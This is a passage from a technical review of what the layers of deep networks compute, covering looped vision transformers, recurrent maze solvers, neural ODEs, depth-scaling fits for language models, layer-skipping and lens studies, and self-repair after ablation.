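| Byra and colleagues | small vision transformer, ImageNet | 2.5 / 22.0 | 31.9% / 21.8% |
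| Byra and colleagues | base vision transformer, ImageNet | 8.6 / 86.6 | 22.1% / 21.1% |
| Byra and colleagues | large vision transformer, ImageNet | 14.6 / 304.3 | 19.5% / 19.2% |

In the wider transformers, one repeated block was nearly as good as a stack of different blocks. The small transformer, whose vectors have only 384 numbers, lost ten percentage points, and training it with 18 steps instead of 12 barely helped.

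However, a repeated step doesn't necessarily refine the answer. When Byra and colleagues read out the base model after each of its 12 steps, accuracy stayed low at first and rose sharply after about the sixth. The attention that locates the object was strongest around the middle, then weakened while accuracy continued to improve. The model apparently used the same weights first to find the object and later to classify it. Part of the low early accuracy may come from the classifier, which was trained only on final vectors, but the shift in attention doesn't depend on the classifier.

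### Vision transformers whose directions settle

The strongest later evidence for convergence comes from Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They trained a few blocks, each applied repeatedly, to reproduce the vectors at every layer of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. Two blocks reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet and three reached 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original. Each block also receives a learned signal for the current layer, so the computation isn't pure repetition. Untrained transformers were easier to reproduce in this way than trained ones, so it isn't clear that the repetition is a product of learning.

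They then followed the direction of each token's vector through DINOv2. Its cosine similarity with the final direction rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1. After a small push, the direction bent back towards its original path. They read this as attraction to a stable direction, which seems to contradict the overshoot in residual networks.

But the vectors also grew longer with depth, and growth alone can produce both effects. Suppose a vector starts at (0, 1) and each of 12 layers adds (1, 0). After six layers its cosine with the final direction is already 0.997, although the updates never shrink. Pushing the vector from (2, 1) to (2, 2) after the second layer turns it by 18 degrees. By the last layer the difference is under 5 degrees, even though every layer still adds (1, 0). If a final normalization removes the length, the answer does become stable, but because the later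 updates dilute the push, not because they correct an error.

The cosine with the last layer must equal 1 at that layer whatever the network does, so this comparison is limited as evidence of convergence. The class token, which collects information for classification, had not settled before the end, since it changed direction sharply in the last layers and late perturbations affected it more than early ones.

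*LoopVGGT* (2026) tests extra steps by repeating groups of four successive layer pairs in VGGT, a vision transformer for three-dimensional geometry. It does this without retraining and damps each repeated step. Repeating pairs 5 to 8 helped, and the final directions stayed within a cosine distance of 0.004 of the normal run. Repeating pairs 12 to 15 or 13 to 16 hurt. Later layers amplified the change to between 0.16 and 0.19, and about 0.07 remained at the end. Small steps late in a loop were not enough to show that the loop helped.

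The state a network converges toward can also change as the network runs. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of ticks. Each tick has a fixed point, the state that repeating that tick's update would reach, and the actual state follows it about one tick behind. A simple classifier trained on these states reached a peak accuracy of about 0.86 by ticks 4 to 6 and later fell to about 0.83, while accuracy from the memory that feeds the model's output stayed near 0.87.

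### Tasks that reward extra steps

Lippl and colleagues limit their conclusion to the four classification tasks they tried. A network can often classify an object directly, whereas an error-correcting method would need a model of how objects produce images, which may be harder to learn. They suggest looking at tasks in which a network must connect distant parts of an image, such as Pathfinder, where it traces a dashed contour from one end to the other. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) had already reported that, on a version of Pathfinder, penalising the Lipschitz constant corrected a recurrent network's unstable behaviour.

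Mazes give clearer evidence. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), a recurrent network marks the route through a maze and produces an output after every iteration. In one representative example, it narrowed down the route until the output was correct at the seventh iteration, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth. The classifiers also approached an answer and then drifted away from it.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, largely removed the drift with two changes to a network that repeats a residual block. Recall gives the block the original problem again at every iteration. Progressive loss runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to improve the answer over a further random number, starting from that result, so the network can't depend on a fixed number of steps.

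The networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97%, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. Some networks solved 201 × 201 mazes using 2,000 iterations. The change per iteration shrank in networks with recall and exploded in those without it.

The interventions by Bansal and colleagues come closest to showing error correction. After 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze, they replaced all the features with zeros, and the network solved the maze again. When they instead inserted features from a different maze, the network with recall returned to the solution of the maze in its input. If the network had been averaging independent contributions, the inserted features would have remained part of the total.

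*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why recall matters. Without it, repeated networks have only countably many fixed points, which can't depend strongly on the input, and the condition for a fixed point, F(h) = 0, doesn't contain the input x. The hand-built inversion block is a fragile special case, since it preserves x in the vector by making the update to x exactly zero. If each step lost 1% of the remaining x, about a third would be left after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000.

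Recall alone doesn't make convergence useful for classification. The properly convergent networks of Lippl and colleagues also received their stage's input at every block, and they still made more errors on CIFAR-10. Mazes are different because larger ones need more steps, so a step that still works after the trained number of iterations is clearly useful.

Even there, the answer can be correct while the vector keeps moving. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran the network of Bansal and colleagues for more than 3,000 iterations. On some mazes the vector alternated between two points, or between two loops, while the output remained correct. A rule that halts the network only when the vector stops changing would never halt it on those mazes. Networks that ended in cycles were as accurate as networks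 that always reached a fixed point.

The network can also settle on a wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues found that its output matched the result of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. This procedure closes off dead ends until only the route is left, but it leaves loops in the answer because they have no dead ends. The training set contained no mazes with loops, and the network's accuracy fell quickly on them. Its outputs had stopped changing by 30 iterations, and running it for longer did not correct them.

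## Do the layers follow a smooth path or average out their errors?

Ordinary image networks approach an answer without converging on it. Their layers might take small steps along one smooth path, or they might add many noisy contributions whose errors partly cancel. Extra layers should help by different amounts in the two cases, and Liu and colleagues tested this on language models.

### Layers as steps along a curve

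An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes a moving point by giving its velocity at every position and time:

dh/ds = f(h, s)

Euler's method, the simplest way to follow such a point on a computer, repeatedly takes a short step in the current direction:

h(s + Δs) = h(s) + Δs · f(h(s), s)

If s stands for depth, this is a residual layer with the update F(h) = Δs · f(h, s). Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps. In their neural ODE, one network gives the velocity at every depth, and a numerical solver sets the steps. They replaced six residual blocks in a small handwritten-digit classifier with a neural ODE. The test error was 0.42%, versus 0.41% for the residual version, and the number of weights fell from 0.60 million to 0.22 million.

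A smooth path is therefore good enough for an easy task, but an ordinary residual network need not follow one. Two paths of an ODE can never cross, because the ODE has only one velocity at each point and depth, but a residual network's paths can cross because it can jump. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) trained 300-layer networks on functions of one variable. The paths were smooth when the network learned x²/2, but they were jagged and crossed each other when it learned −x²/2.

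They also calculated how far a network can stray from a matching ODE. In their networks each of the N layers has weights θ_n and adds an update divided by N:

x_(n+1) = x_n + f(x_n, θ_n) / N

If f changes smoothly from layer to layer, the distance between the network and the ODE shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of layers. Otherwise it may not shrink at all. Suppose the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1, and each layer adds θ²/N. The layers then add 1 in total. If the ODE's weights follow straight lines between 1 and −1, θ² averages 1/3, so the ODE adds only 1/3 regardless of the number of layers. The vector in this example moves by the same amount at every layer, so weights that jump between layers can still produce a smooth path.

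### Whether training keeps neighbouring layers similar

Neighbouring layers that start out similar receive nearly the same vector and nearly the same gradient, so training should change them in nearly the same way. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks whose updates are linear in the vector, if the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear networks that start with the same weights in every layer and divide each update by the number of layers. After any fixed amount of training, such a network approaches an ODE as its depth grows. But the paper's bound on the difference between neighbouring layers grows exponentially with training time, so it may be too loose to be useful for a network of ordinary depth after long training.

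Most networks start with different random weights in each layer. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained fully connected networks with up to about 10,000 layers and plotted the weights against depth. With the smooth activation function tanh, the rescaled weights followed a smooth curve. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero, they jumped like the steps of a random walk. A stochastic differential equation, which adds continual random kicks to the motion, describes the ReLU networks better. The researchers found at least three patterns across their networks, and none matched the assumptions behind neural ODEs.

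The size of the updates determines whether such randomness survives in a very deep network. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length u, the sum has a length of about u√L. With u = 1/√L, that length stays near 1 at any depth, and the path remains jagged. With u = 1/L, the random parts add up to only about 1/√L, so they fade as the network deepens and leave the average update.

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, used this effect to show that a network can approach an ODE even if every layer starts with independent random weights. In the networks he analysed, each of the L layers contains M units, such as neurons or attention heads, and the residual scale is 1/(LM). After a fixed number of training steps, the distance from the limiting ODE is at most of the order of

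1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method. The second is a sampling error, because each layer supplies only M random samples of the average update that the ODE follows. In a small experiment with ten training examples, the errors closely matched 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). For 100 layers of one unit each, the two terms are 0.0015 and 0.022, so sampling accounts for most of the error.

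The layers can therefore do both. The vector can follow a smooth path on average even when most of each layer's update is noise, because the noise averages out over many layers. Chizat compares this to training on small random batches of data, where each step is noisy but the steps together follow the gradient.

Ordinary networks may take steps that are too large for any of these limits to apply. Sander and colleagues tried to save memory by running a network backwards to recover each block's input from its output. They estimated the block's update from the output, then subtracted it. This works if the updates are small and change gently with their input. Training failed when they used the method on a 23-block stage of a 101-layer ImageNet network. Even if training had succeeded, the path might not have been smooth, because the method doesn't require neighbouring layers to be similar.

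### Many short routes through one network

The averaging account has its roots in the way Veit and colleagues rewrote the residual equation. For two blocks, it becomes

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

In a residual network with two blocks, data can bypass both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2^n. In a network of 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27 of them, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

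Deleting a block removes half of all paths, and deleting ten leaves one in 1,024. (The paper puts this at roughly one in a million, which is a slip.) The longest paths suffer most, because a path survives only if none of its blocks is missing. Of the paths that pass through x blocks, the fraction that survives the deletion of d blocks is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten of 54 blocks gone, about 10% of the ten-block paths survive, but only 0.04% of the 27-block paths. With twenty gone, only 0.5% of the ten-block paths are left. Veit and colleagues found that performance fell severely at that point, after a modest decline up to ten deletions.

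This pattern would make sense if the network relied mainly on short paths. To test that, they sent the training gradient back through randomly chosen blocks and around the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that most of its paths were short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

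Short paths through a network don't necessarily make independent contributions to its output. If f_2 is nonlinear, f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) doesn't split into one contribution from y_0 and another from f_1(y_0). For example, if f_2 squares its input and both terms are 1, the result is 4, but squaring each term and adding gives 2. A path of 17 blocks can also carry out a long serial computation. The experiments show that training doesn't need the longest chains, but later blocks in the remaining chains may still depend on earlier ones.

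*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tests the averaging idea more directly by replacing depth with parallel branches. It reports an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10 for a 14-layer network with ten branches per block. Two versions of the 110-layer network, with the same number of weights, had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer network with 23 branches did worse, at 7.37%. Parallel branches can't use each other's results, so most of the 110-layer network's depth was unnecessary for this task, though some was needed. Chizat's formula has a similar trade-off, because the sampling error depends on the product LM while the step error depends on L alone.

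### What four times the depth should buy

Liu and colleagues derived how the loss should fall with depth under each account. Suppose a network has ℓ layers, and its final vector is a small distance from the best possible one. The loss is flat at its minimum, so the extra loss grows with the square of that distance.

On a smooth path, each step has length 1/ℓ. The velocity changes by an amount of order 1/ℓ during the step, and Euler's method ignores this change, so each layer makes an error of order 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, ℓ of them add up to √ℓ times one error:

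√ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, so the extra loss is of order 1/ℓ³

With averaging, the error in each layer's approximation doesn't shrink with depth, but the layer supplies only a 1/ℓ share of the total, so it contributes an error of order 1/ℓ:

√ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, so the extra loss is of order 1/ℓ

The first prediction depends on the errors being independent. If all the errors on a smooth path pointed the same way, they would add up to ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ, and the loss would fall only as 1/ℓ². Errors of Euler's method can add up this way. In an example from Sander and colleagues, where the velocity changes at a constant rate a, the final error is exactly a/(2N).

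| Account | Error per layer | Total error | Extra loss | Extra loss after quadrupling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path, independent errors | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ^1.5 | 1/ℓ³ | 1/64 |
| Smooth path, errors in one direction | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ² | 1/16 |
| Averaging, independent errors | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ | 1/4 |

Suppose limited depth adds 0.064 to a model's loss. Quadrupling the depth would cut that to 0.001 if the layers follow a smooth path and make independent errors, but only to 0.016 if the layers average out their errors.

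### How language models change with depth

Liu and colleagues first looked for signs that each layer builds a new level of abstraction. If it does, easy tokens should need fewer layers. They ran two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a 24-layer language model, and measured how far each layer turned each token's vector. The first and last layers turned the vectors by nearly a right angle. In the layers between, the vectors of 99.6% of tokens turned by similar, smaller angles at every layer. The other 0.4% stopped turning early, and the ones the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents.

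In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vectors by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen and OPT models behaved similarly, although the last few layers in OPT seemed to do separate work. This counts against the idea that deeper models keep the same early layers and add new stages at the end. It is weaker evidence against serial composition in general, because equal angles show only that the layers make changes of similar size. Two such layers could still do different things, with one using the other's result.

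Updates should be even and shrinking whether the layers follow a smooth path or average out their errors, so Liu and colleagues also compared the directions of neighbouring updates. The directions were only weakly correlated, which counts against a simple smooth path. Language models also tolerate skipped and reordered layers, as averaging predicts.

Neighbouring updates can be weakly correlated even if the network follows the noisy smooth path that Chizat describes. Suppose each update combines a shared part of length 1 with an independent random part of length 3, at right angles to it. The cosine between two neighbouring updates is then about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. Over 100 layers, the shared parts add up to 100 and the random parts only to about 30, so most of the movement comes from the shared part, even though it is barely visible in any pair of neighbours.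 The layers are averaging out their errors if the shared part stays the same throughout the network, but their average path is a smooth curve if it turns gradually with depth. Comparing updates from distant layers could help to tell these cases apart, because on a curved path the updates would have less in common as the distance between layers grows.

The depth exponent comes from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models of many sizes that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Liu and colleagues assumed that the loss splits into separate terms:

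loss = L_0 + c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D

Here m is the width (the length of the vector), D is the number of training tokens, and L_0 is the loss that no model could avoid. They excluded the 40 points with the highest loss, fitted the other 203, and obtained a depth exponent α_ℓ of 1.2 ± 0.3. The exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the unusual first and last layers out of the count. Both values are consistent with the 1 that averaging predicts and are far from 3.

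The fit is good, with an average error of 0.4%, but it depends on the assumed form. Liu and colleagues did not derive the separation into terms from first principles, and they left out terms that combine width and depth. Depth also grew with width in the Chinchilla models, roughly as width to the power 0.67, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the original error of 0.3, so the true uncertainty is unclear.

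An exponent of 1 would also fit the noisy smooth path. For blocks made of two-layer perceptrons, like the feed-forward sublayers of a transformer, Chizat's sampling error is √(d/(LM)), where d is the length of the vector, L is the depth, and M is the number of hidden units. Transformer designers usually make M a fixed multiple of d, so the error depends only on depth and is proportional to 1/√L. If the limiting network is close to the best possible one, the extra loss is proportional to the square of this error, and therefore to 1/L.

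### Teachers with smooth and jagged paths

To see how the two accounts look in practice, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on data they controlled. A fixed "teacher" network with 128 blocks converted random inputs into probabilities over 128 outputs, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 blocks learned to reproduce these probabilities. The teacher and students all used vectors of 32 numbers, so the students' errors could not be due to vectors that were too small.

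Some teachers used the same weights in every block, which made their paths smooth. Others used independent random weights, so their vectors moved like a random walk. A student can't follow a random walk in fewer, larger steps, because the walk has no steady velocity. The student can still learn the overall transformation and divide it among its layers.

With independent teacher weights, the depth exponent was close to 1 in every condition. Much like those of language models, the students' updates were even across depth, shrank in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and were nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers. With smooth teachers, the exponent reached 3 in students that had finished learning.

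In a further test, each student block first estimated the midpoint of its step and then computed the update there. This second-order method follows a smooth curve more accurately but gives no advantage in averaging. With smooth teachers, the exponent rose to about 4, short of the predicted 5, perhaps because the larger students had not finished learning. With independent teacher weights, it stayed near 1.

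But smooth teachers also produced an exponent near 1 when the students were undertrained. Early in training, each layer misses its part of the curve by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ, while a well-trained step has a smaller error, proportional to 1/ℓ². If the early errors are independent, the loss falls as 1/ℓ, just as in averaging. In one set of runs, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 as training continued. Training was much slower when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, and those students were still learning after 80,000 steps.

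Liu and colleagues set this explanation aside for language models because they are interested in how loss depends on depth once training has converged. The Chinchilla models may not have converged. The fitted data term implies that more training tokens would have lowered their loss, and the next word is often easy to predict, which produces the kind of peaked target that slowed the students down. The exponent alone therefore can't rule out that the layers follow a smooth path but are undertrained.

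The angles between neighbouring updates don't show whether the layers follow a smooth path or average out their errors either. They were smaller in students with smooth teachers than in other students, but still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network might explain this. They present averaging as the likely explanation for their results, but accept that another mechanism could produce the same exponent and similar updates.

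Averaging can also coexist with composition if groups of layers do different jobs. Liu and colleagues looked for such groups in Pythia-12B with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, then restored the original vector at one layer and position at a time. Restoring vectors at the name helped in an earlier group of layers, while restoring them at "downtown" helped in a later group. The earlier group apparently retrieves facts about the landmark, and the later group uses them to find the city.

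The recovery varied from layer to layer within each group, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of noisy, redundant work. The evidence is weak because it comes from one sentence and one sample of noise. The residual stream also carries a restored vector forward, so restoring it at any of several layers could help even if only one of them had done the work. More broadly, they suggest that extra depth enlarges the groups without adding new ones, so the loss can fall in the way averaging predicts even though one group depends on another.

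### What layers do to a small change

Both of Liu and colleagues' calculations simply add up the layers' errors. In a real network, later layers transform an earlier error before it reaches the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured this through each layer's Jacobian, which shows how a small change in its input changes its output. For a residual layer,

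J = I + R

where I is the identity, which passes the change along untouched, and R is the Jacobian of the update. They computed J for 1,000 texts in three language models. Each vector passed through a layer without the rest of its text, so the measurements leave out attention to other positions.

They compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions of the amplified changes. The overlap is 1 if the two sets coincide, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29, so early layers mostly rotate a change into new directions, while late layers tend to keep it within the same set. OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B showed the same trend.

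The late layers look symmetric largely because the identity makes up more of J. For R alone, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer of Llama. A plain gradient step on a fixed loss would make R a multiple of that loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is always symmetric. The low overlap is therefore further evidence that the updates are not plain gradient steps, even late in the network.

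Some of this pattern comes from training. In an OLMo model, training lowered the overlap from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones, so it added rotation, especially before the late layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of J come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. A random matrix of this size would have about 99%, so the strength of the rotation is more informative than this percentage.

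Their comparison of neighbouring layers counts against a simple smooth path. If two neighbouring layers were nearly the same function, the first layer's main output directions should overlap with the second layer's main input directions about as much as with its own input directions. In Llama's late layers, the overlap within a layer averaged about 0.56. Between neighbouring layers, it was close to the random value of 0.016, apart from a small rise at the last layer. Layers that were independent samples around a smooth average would also show this low overlap, so the result is stronger evidence against similar neighbours than against Chizat's version.

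Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change is transformed on its way to the output. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result with an effective rank, which is low when a few directions dominate. Out of 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. They conclude that only about seven directions survive, but the effective rank can be low even if the others don't disappear. If a network stretched one direction a thousandfold and left the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank would be about 1.1.

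Either way, an error's effect on the output depends heavily on its direction and on the layer where it arises. An early error in a direction that later layers strongly amplify can outweigh many later errors, so errors don't cancel as evenly as they would in a plain average.

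## What do language models do in their early, middle and late layers?

The effect of an error depends on the layer where it arises, so averages over a whole network can hide differences in what its layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such differences in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their plots show results for Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

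### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the stream:

‖F(h)‖ / ‖h‖

Adding a vector of length 1 to a vector of length 100 barely changes its direction, so the length of an update matters relative to the length of the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The fall was steepest in the attention sublayers.

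They then took the cosine between each update and the stream it joins. A negative cosine means the update erases some of what the stream contains, a positive one means it strengthens what is there, and zero means it adds something new. The first layer's cosine was close to zero, and the next few were mostly positive. The remaining layers in the first half mostly erased what the stream contained. Near the middle, the cosine abruptly turned positive, and later layers strengthened what was already there.

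This cosine can hide changes to individual features because it is computed over the whole stream. If the stream is (10, 1) and the update is (1, −1), the update erases the second feature, yet its cosine with the stream is 0.63. A positive cosine also doesn't show that the prediction is getting sharper, because the part of an update that points along the stream only lengthens the vector, and the final normalization removes the added length.

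Some of the erasing happens between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of all pairs of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's update tended to oppose the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If two such updates have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. Where it did appear, it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. These reversals are evidence that the network doesn't follow a smooth path to its answer, but they aren't evidence against refinement.

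### Skipping a layer

To find out which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and let the rest of the network run. For every later layer l, they compared its new update, F′_l, with its usual one:

‖F_l − F′_l‖ / ‖F_l‖

If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 3), the result is 1/5. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts because a layer might matter only occasionally. A low value therefore means no token in the sample showed much effect, but a high value could come from a single token.

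Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the updates of later layers, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping a layer in the first half did.

Csordás and colleagues then isolated each layer's effect on future tokens by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring what changed after that position. Apart from a few layers near the top, the second half of the layers had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens. The second half also affected the predictions there much less than the first half did.

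Some decline of this kind is unavoidable, because later tokens can use an earlier token's results only through attention, and a layer near the end has few attention sublayers after it. That doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle of the network. The size of the updates may explain part of that drop, because removing a relatively small update barely changes the normalized vector that the next layers receive.

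Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the probabilities for the current token and computes little that other layers or tokens reuse. Logit lens readings support this, since they began to approach the model's final output at about the same depth. But ensemble averaging would also produce layers that affect the output and hardly affect one another. If each late layer corrected the error left by earlier layers, removing one should noticeably change the updates of later layers.

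The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, gave similar results, and so did a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B the contrast between the halves was weaker. Qwen 3 32B differed more. Its early layers made little use of one another's outputs from previous tokens. It began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, past the middle of the network, and a single layer did most of the combining.

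Two later studies tested more models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied related measures to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found under-used depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks. It also says that measures of effective depth need better validation. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the skipping test on protein models, where late layers again tended to have little effect on later computation. Models that don't generate their sequences from left to right had a second region of weak effects in the early layers.

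### A deep model as a stretched shallow one

Llama's second half might still do something that a shallower model can't. Csordás and colleagues investigated this by comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the deeper, separately trained Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured how far each map's prediction was from the true vector, relative to that vector's length.

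Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a vector from halfway through the small model best predicted one from about halfway through the large model. Csordás and colleagues infer that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. This inference agrees with the smaller turns that Liu and colleagues measured in the middle layers of deeper models.

The maps cover only one pair of models. Both models start from the same tokens and predict the same next word, so their first layers should resemble each other, and so should their last. The match in the middle layers is more informative. Even there, anything new that the larger model computes would be in the part of its vector that the map fails to predict, and even the best match can leave a large error. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models did score higher, even after controlling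 for width.

Csordás and colleagues also tested multi-step questions and found no sign that models used more depth on questions with more steps. This result is more relevant to serial composition than to refinement.

### Where one stage gives way to another

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) divide the network into four stages. They first deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, and changing the last layers also did more damage than changing the middle ones. Swapping two middle layers was less harmful than deleting one.

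Early layers join pieces of words and names into units in the first stage, detokenization. The next stage, feature engineering, builds features such as the sense of a word in its context. From about the middle of the network, prediction ensembling turns these features into candidates for the next token. In the last layers, residual sharpening suppresses unlikely candidates.

The deletions and swaps separate the two ends of the network from its middle, but they don't show where feature engineering ends and prediction begins. Lad and colleagues use other evidence to locate that boundary. A classifier that reads word senses from the stream, such as the two meanings of "bank", did best at intermediate layers. Logit-lens readings remained spread over many words until about the middle and then narrowed. Neurons that promote particular words appeared around the middle, became most common at about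 85% of the depth, and then declined as neurons that suppress particular words increased.

The neuron counts are less independent of the lens than they seem, because Lad and colleagues classified each neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding. They would have missed an early neuron that promoted a word in a different format from the one the unembedding reads.

They have better evidence for the last stage, because they intervened there too. Running a block of five layers from the second half twice made the output more confident, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. A converged answer would not have changed, so the late layers evidently sharpen the prediction without fully converging.

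*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models answer multiple-choice questions, the valid options reach the top of the ranking within the first half of the network, according to the tuned lens, and the later layers choose among them. The researchers tested this by copying the vector at the answer position of a question about sentiment into the same layer of a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter if the vector was inserted in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was inserted in a later one. The lens predicted the depth at which the answers changed well in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" was a leading candidate although it wasn't an option.

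*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) divides the layers into three phases, whose boundaries depend entirely on trained lenses. The researchers trained a tuned lens for each layer of eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models, found the directions in the residual stream that each lens corrects most strongly, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose over the first 20% of the network, stayed high for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. They interpret these phases as introducing candidates for the next word, promoting one above the others, and converting it into a form that the unembedding can use. In deeper models, most of the extra layers fell in the middle phase, about 89% in Qwen 2.5 and 62% in OLMo 2.

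The number of phases is partly an assumption of the method. Lombardo and colleagues looked for exactly one boundary in each half of the similarity curve, which always gives three phases. The curves do have one broad hump, as the method requires, but the method would miss any further change within the plateau. They also averaged the absolute value of the cosine between update and stream, so they couldn't have seen the change from erasing to strengthening that Csordás and colleagues found.

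Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* to follow how a model's vectors change from representing the current word to predicting the next one. In an example from Gemma 2 2B, the vector for "musical" decoded to "musical" in the early layers and to "instrument" near the end. For several other words in the passage, the vectors in the middle layers didn't decode to anything meaningful. The switch came around layer 17 of 26.

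| Study | What changes | Approximate depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | the directions that the lens corrects become stable | 20% | tuned lens |
| Csordás and colleagues | layers stop influencing later tokens | 50% | layer skipping |
| Csordás and colleagues | updates shrink and begin to strengthen the stream | 50% | direct measurement |
| Lad and colleagues | readings narrow and word-promoting neurons appear | 50% | logit lens, neuron weights |
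| Gupta and colleagues | the model starts choosing among the options | by the middle | tuned lens, swapped vectors |
| Lys and colleagues | readings switch from the current word to the next | 65% | logit lens |
| Lombardo and colleagues | the directions that the lens corrects change again | 79% | tuned lens |
| Lad and colleagues | word-suppressing neurons take over | last 10–15% | neuron weights |

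The change near the middle is the best supported, because experiments that skip layers and experiments that swap vectors both give evidence for it without using a lens. A separate final stage is also plausible. Csordás and colleagues saw larger relative updates in the last few layers, and Lombardo and colleagues measured updates up to ten times as long in their final phase. The only evidence for the boundary at 20% comes from the tuned lens. These studies used different models and tasks, and Lad and colleagues say that their boundaries are approximate and that several stages may share a layer.

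### When later layers make up for a missing part

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This self-repair looks like the response to error that distinguishes refinement from averaging. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate for missing parts.

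Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention sublayer. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

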